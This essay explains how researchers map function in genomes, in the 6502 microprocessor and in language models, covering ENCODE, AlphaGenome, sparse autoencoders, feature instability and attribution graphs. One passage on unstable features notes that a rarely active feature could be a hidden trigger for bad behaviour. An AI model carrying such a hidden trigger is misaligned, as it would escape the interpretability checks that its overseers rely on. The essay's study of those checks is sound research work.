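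Biochemical evidence shows where DNA is active and in which cells, but the activity may be a side effect. In developing red blood cells, for example, the protein GATA1 is essential at some of the sites where it binds but has no detectable effect at many others. How much DNA counts as active also depends on the threshold researchers set. For one major class of RNA, 70% of the DNA that produced it yielded less than about one copy per cell. Many of the experiments also mark several hundred DNA letters around a binding site only a dozen letters long, so most of the marked letters may not be involved.

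Evolutionary evidence can show that a sequence matters even when no one knows what it does, but it reveals little about functions that only humans have. Kellis and colleagues pointed out that revised methods raised the conserved share of the genome from 5% to between 12% and 15%, and that studies of human populations suggested a further 4% to 11%. Even the highest of these estimates add up to only 26%.

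Genetic evidence comes from changing the DNA and observing the result. Many biologists regard it as the gold standard, but it is slow to gather. It can also miss functions that matter only in rare cells, and functions that another stretch of DNA can take over, as the builders of the minimal cell found.

These tests can give different results, as they do for three stretches of DNA near the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. All three are open in the relevant cells. The first, HS2, also boosts its target genes in laboratory tests and is conserved, meaning that it has barely changed during mammalian evolution, so it passes every test. The second boosts a gene but shows almost no conservation. The third shows almost no conservation and doesn't boost a gene in the laboratory test, yet it helps adults switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin, a change of timing specific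 to primates. A biologist who required conservation would reject the second and third, and one who relied on the boosting test would reject the third.

The same problem affects estimates for the whole genome. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of biochemical and evolutionary evidence into a score and gave another estimate, that 33.3% of the genome is functional. The table compares this with figures from the ENCODE paper and the older estimate from evolution.

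| Test | Share of the genome that passes |
|---|---|
| Any biochemical signal in any cell type | 80.4% |
| Copied into RNA | 62% |
| Combined score above 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Open DNA | 15.2% |
| Direct contact with a regulatory protein | 8.5% |
| Strongly conserved across mammals | about 5% |
| Codes for protein | 1.2% |

None of these figures is simply wrong, because each measures something different. They become misleading when someone calls DNA "functional" without naming the test. ENCODE has since become more careful. Its 2020 paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, requires a biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic role" in controlling genes or the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, published alongside it, describes nearly a million human regulatory elements but calls them "candidate" elements.

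### From a variant to a mechanism

A doctor needs to know whether one changed letter in a patient's DNA matters. In 2010, as the cost of sequencing was falling fast, the geneticist Elaine Mardis described the difficulty in the title of an article, *The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?* A person's genome differs from the reference at roughly 4 to 5 million places. An expert who spent one minute on each of 4.5 million differences would need 75,000 hours, or about 37 person-years, more than it took to proofread FlyWire's whole fly brain. Software therefore has to discard nearly all of the differences before a person looks at any.

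Many of the remaining variants are too rare for anyone to compare enough carriers with non-carriers. When a laboratory cannot tell whether a variant is harmful, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance". ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share these classifications, contains more variants in this category than in any other.

For common variants, the statistical evidence linking them to disease is good, but the mechanism is unknown. Researchers compare the DNA of thousands of people and look for variants that are more frequent in those with a disease. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so this method identifies a region containing dozens of candidates. Birney estimated that only 10% to 15% of the variants with the strongest statistical signal are the cause or lie within 200 letters of it.

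The obesity variants in the gene *FTO* show how long it can take to find which gene a variant affects. In 2007 Frayling, Timpson and colleagues found that adults with two copies of a common version of this region weighed about 3 kilograms more on average than those with none. The variants lie in an intron of *FTO*, so researchers studied that gene and found that mice without it were lean. But in 2014 Smemo, Tena and colleagues showed that the region contacts another gene, *IRX3*, about half a million letters away. In human brain tissue, the variants were associated with the activity of *IRX3* but not *FTO*.

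A year later, Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues traced the effect to a single DNA letter. In the risk version, a C replaces a T and disrupts the site where a protein normally binds to repress *IRX3* and its neighbour *IRX5*. Both genes then become more active in the precursors of fat cells, and the cells store more energy and burn less as heat. The researchers reversed the effect by changing the C back to a T in cells from people with the risk version.

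An intervention supports this explanation, which came eight years after the first association was found. ENCODE-style maps helped the team choose which cells to study. Anyone who had labelled the region by its nearest gene had picked the wrong gene. The explanation may still be incomplete, because later experiments suggest that the region also acts in the brain.

### AlphaGenome

A newer approach predicts a variant's effects without first working out the mechanism. Google DeepMind announced such a model in June 2025, in *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), and the journal version appeared as *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026). AlphaGenome is a neural network that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory experiments would measure along that stretch, in some cases letter by letter. The measurements include RNA levels, open DNA,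 histone tags, protein binding, the places where cells cut and join RNA, and contacts between distant parts of a chromosome. Much of the training data came from ENCODE.

To assess a variant, a researcher runs the model with the reference letter and again with the changed one, then compares the predictions. The model makes 5,930 predictions for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA. It matched or outperformed the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026). It also reproduced the known effects of mutations that cause leukaemia by switching on the gene *TAL1*.

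Predicting the effects of variants by computer could considerably shorten the search for a mechanism. A researcher can predict the effect of every single-letter change in a suspicious region, then test only the best candidates in cells. A region of 500 letters, with three possible substitutions for each, requires 1,500 predictions. Testing that many changes in a laboratory would be a large programme of work. But the result is only a list of predicted effects, and researchers still have to find out which protein attaches at each site and what it does.

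AlphaGenome has other limits. Kosiorek notes in a keynote on the model that it was trained on only two genomes, the human and mouse references. It learned from differences between places in a genome, and its training data did not include the differences between people that it is now used to assess. Avsec and Latysheva acknowledge that it has difficulty with control regions more than 100,000 letters from the gene they control. *IRX3* is about 500,000 letters from the obesity variant in the *FTO* region, so this is the kind of case in which the model is least dependable. A commentary, *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation*, adds that the model does not always capture how RNA processing differs between tissues.

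AlphaGenome predicts molecular effects, not disease. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* classifies it this way and says that its results have to be combined with other evidence, such as which tissue and stage of development matter in the disease. A variant can change a histone tag in a liver cell without making anyone ill. AlphaGenome therefore has the same problem as ENCODE, because it predicts biochemical signals but not which of them matter.

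### Features inside Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, was trained without such measurements to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. In their 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into features, then compared these with existing annotations.

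Some features matched categories that biologists already use. One was active at the boundaries between exons and introns, and others corresponded to coding sequences or to common shapes in the encoded proteins. Features learned this way also picked out exons in woolly mammoth DNA. Another feature responded to viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections, although these lie in a different part of the genome.

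This is good evidence that a network can discover real biological categories from sequence alone. But the researchers found these features by looking for matches with known annotations, so their results tell us little about the features that match nothing. Those could represent unknown biology, a mixture of several things or an accident of training, and researchers can't tell which from a gene catalogue. A match is also only a correlation. A feature that is active on exons may have no influence on the model's predictions, just as open DNA may have no influence on a gene. Researchers have to change the feature and see whether the predictions change.

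### Is the genome a script?

The 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* argues that the task given to such models may be impossible, because the genome is not a script, a blueprint or a program. In bacteria, a transcription factor often works like a key in a lock. In humans, transcription factors act in groups, and the same one can raise a gene's activity in one cell and lower it in another. One control region may affect several genes, and one gene may depend on many control regions. Some of these regions lie millions of letters away and reach their gene only when the DNA folds into a loop, and the loops constantly form and dissolve. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, calls it "embarrassing" that biologists still don't know where all the control regions are.

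The essay is right that the sequence alone cannot determine what a cell does, since cells with the same sequence behave differently. AlphaGenome therefore makes separate predictions for each cell type in its training data. This works only for cell types and stages of development that somebody has already measured. Bickmore identifies the missing data on other cell types and stages as the main gap, and expects the model to be useful within limits.

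The essay's broader doubt is less convincing. A system can depend heavily on context and still have parts that people can predict and explain. The *FTO* variant affects a distant gene through folded DNA, and only in particular cells, yet researchers found the letter responsible and reversed its effect. AlphaGenome's test results also show that the sequence contains much information about local molecular effects, though far less about a person's health, which also depends on diet and environment. Bickmore herself thinks that people will understand how the genome works, and that biologists already have the beginnings of a common framework.

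## The 6502 microprocessor: a test with a known answer

Nobody knows the right explanation of a brain in advance, so neuroscientists can't check directly whether their methods lead to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying those methods to a machine that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor (the chip that carries out a computer's instructions) from 1975. It ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari game console. Jonas told Science News that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

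### From photographs to a working simulation

According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011), the paper designs for the 6502 are long gone. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman therefore recovered the circuit from the chip itself. They removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface through a microscope, then stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed that too. They outlined every wire and conducting region in the images as a polygon.

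Software worked out the circuit from where polygons in different layers overlap. For example, a certain kind of wire forms a transistor, an electrically controlled switch, where it crosses a conducting region. This produced a list of 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The team inferred another 1,018 transistors from the rest of the circuit because the photographs did not show them. These are of a simpler kind, which holds a wire at a high voltage unless something pulls it down.

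According to the Visual 6502 team's *F.A.Q*, the reconstruction took one person six weeks of spare time, though the simulation software took many months more. The team also spent about two months trying to automate the outlining. They gave up because cleaning up the software's output was more work than drawing the polygons by hand, whereas in the fly brain, correcting a machine's tracing was far quicker than tracing by hand.

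In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) reported only eight errors among the map's more than 20,000 components, and they corrected all eight as they went along. Their simulation treats each transistor as a perfect switch and ignores electrical delays and leakage. Even so, when they combined it with a simulation of the Atari's video chip, it ran the original games. No brain map has passed such a strict test, partly because nobody can yet describe what each neuron does with its inputs as exactly as engineers can describe a transistor.

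### What a correct explanation contains

The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. A clock signal, which switches regularly between high and low, keeps these steps in order. The instruction decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Small stores called registers hold one byte (eight binary digits) each, and the arithmetic unit does sums. Given an add instruction, for example, the decoder makes the arithmetic unit add two numbers and store the result. The next instruction might copy that result to memory.

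Each of these parts can itself be explained at a lower level. The arithmetic unit contains a chain of one-bit adders, each of which adds two binary digits and passes on any carry, much as people do on paper. An adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is low only when both of its inputs are high. An engineer can make a NAND gate by putting two transistors in a row between the output wire and the ground, so that the wire connects to the ground only when both are on, and adding a third transistor that otherwise holds the wire high.

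An engineer can follow the explanation down to single transistors but seldom needs to. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would at least point towards this hierarchy of parts.

### Three games and no player

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded every transistor while each game started up and ran without a player. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, and the team had not reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

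Jonas and Kording first analysed the connections, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types by their wiring and position. One type stored a digital state, two others mostly reversed a signal, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These functional differences were real, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew the chip, and the types did not show how it executes an instruction.

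Jonas and Kording next made tuning curves, which neuroscientists often use to show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the outside world, such as the angle of a line. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they examined have no direct role in setting it. The pattern probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity change between stages of a game.

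Correlations between transistors were no more informative. Most pairs in a sample of 64 had little correlation, yet the transistors as a group were far from independent. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions, although neuroscientists who have found it in real neurons often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact.

Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. The method correctly linked the decoder to the registers, and the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of sums. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not already know how the chip worked could not have told the true links from the false ones.

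Finally, they used dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of many parts as a mixture of a few underlying signals. They chose six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had picked up something real and important, but without the 25 known signals, a researcher would have had six unlabelled signals and no way to tell which mattered.

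### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each one to stay on. They counted a game as failed if it did not draw its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

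Some of the 186 transistors in the third row stopped Donkey Kong, but not the other two games, when removed. This result is sound, but "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a misleading name, because engineers finished the chip six years before the game came out in 1981 and can't have designed any part of it for the game. These transistors do simple jobs that any program might need. Perhaps Donkey Kong uses a particular instruction before its first frame and the other two games don't. A fourth game that used the same instruction would also fail, so testing more games could only shorten the list of transistors that stop only Donkey Kong. The 1,565 transistors with no effect are not necessarily useless, because a game may need some of them after the first frame.

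In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The same experimental result may fit several roles. They recommend stating the suspected operation, then working out what else should change and what should stay the same if the part performs it.

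Suppose a researcher suspects that a transistor passes the carry from the third binary digit to the fourth. In binary, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001, which needs that carry to reach 1000, or 8. Without the carry, the answer is 0. But 3 + 1 should still make 4, because its carries stop at the third digit. Both predictions should hold in any program that uses the adder, so testing them gives much better evidence about the transistor than a list of games that fail to start.

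### A chip is not a brain

Jonas and Kording conclude that current methods may not produce a meaningful understanding of the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect. Their conclusion assumes that the methods failed on the chip, that the test was fair, and that methods which fail on a chip are unlikely to do better on a brain. The published replies mostly accept that the methods failed but dispute the other two assumptions.

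Jonas and Kording agree that chips and brains differ greatly. Neurons are slower than transistors and far more varied, and a typical neuron has many more inputs. But the two think many of these differences make the chip easier to study. It has few modules and one main type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can do any experiment on it.

A system can be simpler than a brain, however, and still be harder to study with a particular method. A processor can run any program, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the programs, which are stored outside the processor. Removing transistors could never have revealed a Donkey Kong circuit, because the chip doesn't have one. Some animal behaviours do have dedicated circuits. When Chalfie and colleagues killed the worm's touch receptors, the worm stopped responding to the touch of a hair, and the obvious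 conclusion, that those cells detect touch, was correct.

Brains also respond to damage differently than chips do. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a blog post about the study, points out that losing a few neurons is more likely to alter behaviour subtly than to abolish it. In one experiment on young zebrafish, destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. This kind of change is more informative than a crash, though it may be harder to interpret. The chip experiment is a good reason to distrust conclusions from removal alone, but it doesn't show that removal is uninformative in animals.

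### Better behaviours and interventions

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour. They think recording a whole game with a player would not have helped either, because the researchers had no hypothesis about behaviour to test. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first analyse how objects move in the game, how the player scores and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip meets those needs.

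Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress suggested that a brain could use this difference by delaying the signals from each ear by various amounts and sending them to neurons that respond only when both arrive together. The neuron that responds indicates the direction of the sound. Biologists later found such an arrangement in the owl, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that biologists would have understood the anatomy without the theory. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, though, so analysing the task suggests what to look for but doesn't establish which mechanism an animal uses.

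This approach would probably work less well on the 6502. Close study of Donkey Kong would mainly reveal the game's rules, rather than the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions, which is the same for every game. A behaviour that isolates part of the chip would be a better choice. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that removing a transistor would show whether that operation needs it. They used only games because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one operation in isolation. Their experiment therefore tests what neuroscientists can currently do with an animal, not how much anyone could learn from the chip.

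NeuWrite West suggests instead controlling the inputs of a small group of transistors and observing the output. A gate with two inputs has only four combinations to try. An adder for two bytes and an incoming carry has 17 binary inputs, or 131,072 combinations, which a computer could test quickly. A researcher could work upwards from transistors to gates and from gates to larger modules. However, it is hard to tell where one module ends and the next begins, and NeuWrite West concedes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules this way.

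### Engineers can read the map

People have used the recovered circuit to explain the chip. Visual 6502 notes that many programmers knew the chip's instructions, but almost nobody except its designers knew how the hardware carried them out. Cox reports that Michael Steil used the circuit map in a conference talk to explain various details and undocumented features. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists other results, including a description of the decoder and a table of all 256 possible instruction codes.

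These engineers knew what to look for because they knew which instructions the chip had to carry out and that processors contain registers, adders and a clock. Jonas and Kording likewise say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches.

The study is therefore weak support for the claim that a perfect map brings no understanding. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that if complete knowledge of the 6502 "resists interpretation", interpreting a language model, which has vastly more parts, must be hopeless. But people with the right background knowledge can interpret the 6502. A better reason for pessimism about language models is that nobody has a comparable list of the parts they ought to contain.

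### Planted answers

Jonas and Kording propose testing new methods on processors. Sequencing laboratories used a similar check when they measured their machines' error rates on DNA whose sequence they already knew. To check explanations this way, researchers need a system whose workings they know because somebody designed it. They can then see whether a method recovers those workings.

Testing a method against a known answer also requires deciding what counts as recovering that answer. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the 6502 study by defining reverse engineering as producing a summary that is faithful and economical. The full list of transistors doesn't meet that standard because it summarises nothing, and neither does "it runs video games", which leaves out the computation.

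*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) recommends testing neuroscience methods on artificial neural networks. These resemble brains more than a processor does, and researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. But training, not a designer, determines how such a network works, so there is usually no known answer to compare a method's results with. Researchers can still check whether a method correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, as FlyHack did with models of the fly's visual system.

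Another approach is to use a whole network as the known answer. Researchers often support a model of a brain area by showing that its activity matches recordings from that area. *System Identification of Neural Systems* tested this practice by replacing the brain recordings with activity from known artificial networks and checking whether the usual comparisons identified the right one. The comparisons' success varied considerably, so a good match with real recordings is uncertain evidence that a model works the way the brain does.

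A test with a known answer is better for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones. If a method can't find an adder in a chip of 3,510 transistors, its users have little reason to trust it on something larger. But the answers people build into such tests tend to be tidy and easy to describe, as in the toy models of superposition. A method could recover those answers and still fail on a network whose organisation developed during training.

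## Maps of features in language models

A language model's weights are already stored on disk, so mapping it starts with finding its parts. A membrane surrounds a fly's neuron, and a letter of DNA is one of four known chemicals, but nothing comparable marks where one part of a language model ends and another begins.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, can respond to several unrelated things, as single neurons can. Heads are therefore no better than neurons as the parts to map, so many researchers look for features instead. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder.

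### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At any point in a language model, the activity is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the list. The autoencoder reads the activity and gives every feature a strength, which is zero for most of them. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for setting strengths, so as to keep this loss small:

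loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here *h* is the real activity, *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, and the *z*s are the strengths. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *h*, and the second penalises the use of features, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the activity perfectly. With λ = 1, the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training favours C. Lowering C's strength to 4.5 reduces the loss further, to 4.75. The rebuilt activity then falls short by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the loss, but the penalty drops to 4.5. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are, a bias called shrinkage. A newer design, the TopK autoencoder, avoids this by dropping the penalty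 and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, often between 32 and 150.

The same arithmetic can produce a more serious fault. Suppose that A stands for "starts with S" and B for everything else the model represents about the word "short". If the dictionary also has a combined feature C for "short", using C alone takes one active feature instead of two, so A stays inactive even though the word starts with S. Barez and colleagues call this absorption. A researcher who relied on A to find words starting with S would miss "short" without any warning.

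Features can also split as the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" may divide usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or less usefully into narrow features that respond to the word in any context. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10% to 50% of features are dead, meaning they almost never activate.

These faults resemble the split and merge errors of connectomics. A proofreader of a fly's brain map can often settle a doubtful case by following the membrane, but there may be no right answer to whether "bank" is one feature or two.

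### Labels written by machine

A researcher can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For a large dictionary, a language model reads a sample of those passages and writes the label instead. To score the label, researchers give a model the label and some new passages, and have the model predict which passages activate the feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and guessing would score about 0.5, so the average label is useful but far from precise. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A label for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", scored 0.99, while another feature's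 label, "punctuation marks", scored 0.49.

A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also overstates how reliably labels pick out activating passages in ordinary text, because most features are rarely active. Suppose that a label classifies 72% of passages correctly, whether or not they activate the feature, and that one passage in 100 activates it. Among 10,000 passages, the label would pick out 72 of the 100 activating ones and 2,772 of the 9,900 others, so fewer than 3% of its selections would be correct.

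Even a high score does not show that the model uses a feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that autoencoders trained on a network with random weights can still produce features with plausible labels. An untrained network's activity depends on the words it receives, and text is full of patterns, so a label can fit a feature well even though the network has learned nothing. ENCODE's biochemical signals had a similar weakness, because they were reproducible whether or not the DNA had a function in the cell.

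Checking the feature labels of a large model would be laborious. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. Labelling them all by hand would take 7,500 person-years, assuming half an hour per feature. Checking machine-written labels at an assumed eighteen seconds each would still take 75 person-years, more than twice the labour of proofreading FlyWire.

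### Two runs, two dictionaries

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it and its counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7, both in the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature and in the one it uses to rebuild the model's activity.

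Only 42% of the features were shared between runs in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 features. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these had good labels, including one with a label score of 0.865 that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another run was almost unrelated. A single run therefore misses features that people could have understood, which is a problem for enumerative safety because it requires a complete list.

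Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, with 16,384 features in each. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The higher figure does not show that dictionaries have become more stable since 2025, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and this one compared only the rebuilding directions.

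Their results are more reassuring about the features that do reappear. Removing these stable features from the rebuilt activity affected the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

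Ignoring the unstable features would still be risky. A feature that is active on one odd string of characters will have little effect on average, but that string could be a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

Much of the instability seems to come from different ways of dividing up the same activity. In a space with three perpendicular axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3 are also perpendicular to one another, and either set can describe every point. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. If one autoencoder found the first set and another found the second, they would have no features in common under the test. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the regions of activity they covered together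 did.

The larger structures may therefore be more reproducible than the parts. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that implement it change. An explanation of a language model may sometimes hold up better than the list of parts it started from, whereas biologists could identify the parts reliably and explained them later, if at all.

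Researchers have tried several ways to make the dictionaries more consistent between runs. Archetypal autoencoders restrict each feature's direction to mixtures of real examples of activity, and their developers reported much better agreement. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that all the runs had started from the same set of directions, so the test did not show whether they would reach the same dictionary from different starting points. *Aligned Training* (2026), which shares authors with that critique, proposes a rival method. It attributes part of the instability to standard training, which can set the detecting and rebuilding directions independently, and reports that its method makes dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B more alike.

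Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activity nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. Choosing features that recur makes the list more reproducible but doesn't make it complete. Barez and colleagues describe an approach that changes the language model itself. Researchers train the model together with its autoencoder and keep the feature directions close to perpendicular, so that each state of the model has only one description. The resulting map describes the altered model rather than the original.

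### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces those connections using a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. While an autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so its features can stand in for those neurons. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer.

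Replacing the neurons with the features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. Small errors can build up from layer to layer. For example, if each of 17 layers had an independent 96% chance of preserving the right answer, all 17 would preserve it only roughly half the time.

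To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding back the activity that the features failed to rebuild, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected version matches the original's activity on that prompt exactly, but this is partly because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed, and the two may still work by different mechanisms. For example, a feature can contribute directly to any later layer, so the replacement may take one step where the original takes several.

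The attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected replacement model. Its nodes are mostly features, and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another. This contribution is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. These values are exact, unlike the synapse counts in a fly connectome, but they describe the replacement model and apply only to a single prompt.

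A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important nodes, typically cutting their number tenfold while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

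The researchers then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The account is a real explanation of one behaviour because it predicted the result of an intervention. Killing the worm's touch receptors supported the account of its touch circuit in the same way.

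Other results were harder to predict. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", became active before it began that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words.

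The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. A trained researcher could sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, but confirming it with experiments took more time. If the failures took as long as the successes, each satisfying result took four to eight hours, not counting those experiments.

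The computing required to map a model's features is small compared with the labour in most biological maps. Barez and colleagues report that a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a common AI processor, or about 20 days on eight of them. The computing required rises quickly with depth, because each layer's features need a separate connection to every later layer. Doubling the layers from 40 to 80, with everything else fixed, makes the transcoders nearly four times as large.

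The largest gap in the graphs concerns attention. They show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. Given the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the test model completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears in the graph's explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mainly influences attention.

Labels can also mislead people reading a graph. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example is active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role in finding the capital. Removing a component can understate its importance. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network sometimes make up for attention heads that researchers have switched off.

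Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. Neuronpedia, an open platform for sharing features, describes replications and extensions by people at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Training a model to be readable

A team at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem of finding parts by training models that are easier to take apart. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept across many neurons.

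The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

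The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the mark the model writes.

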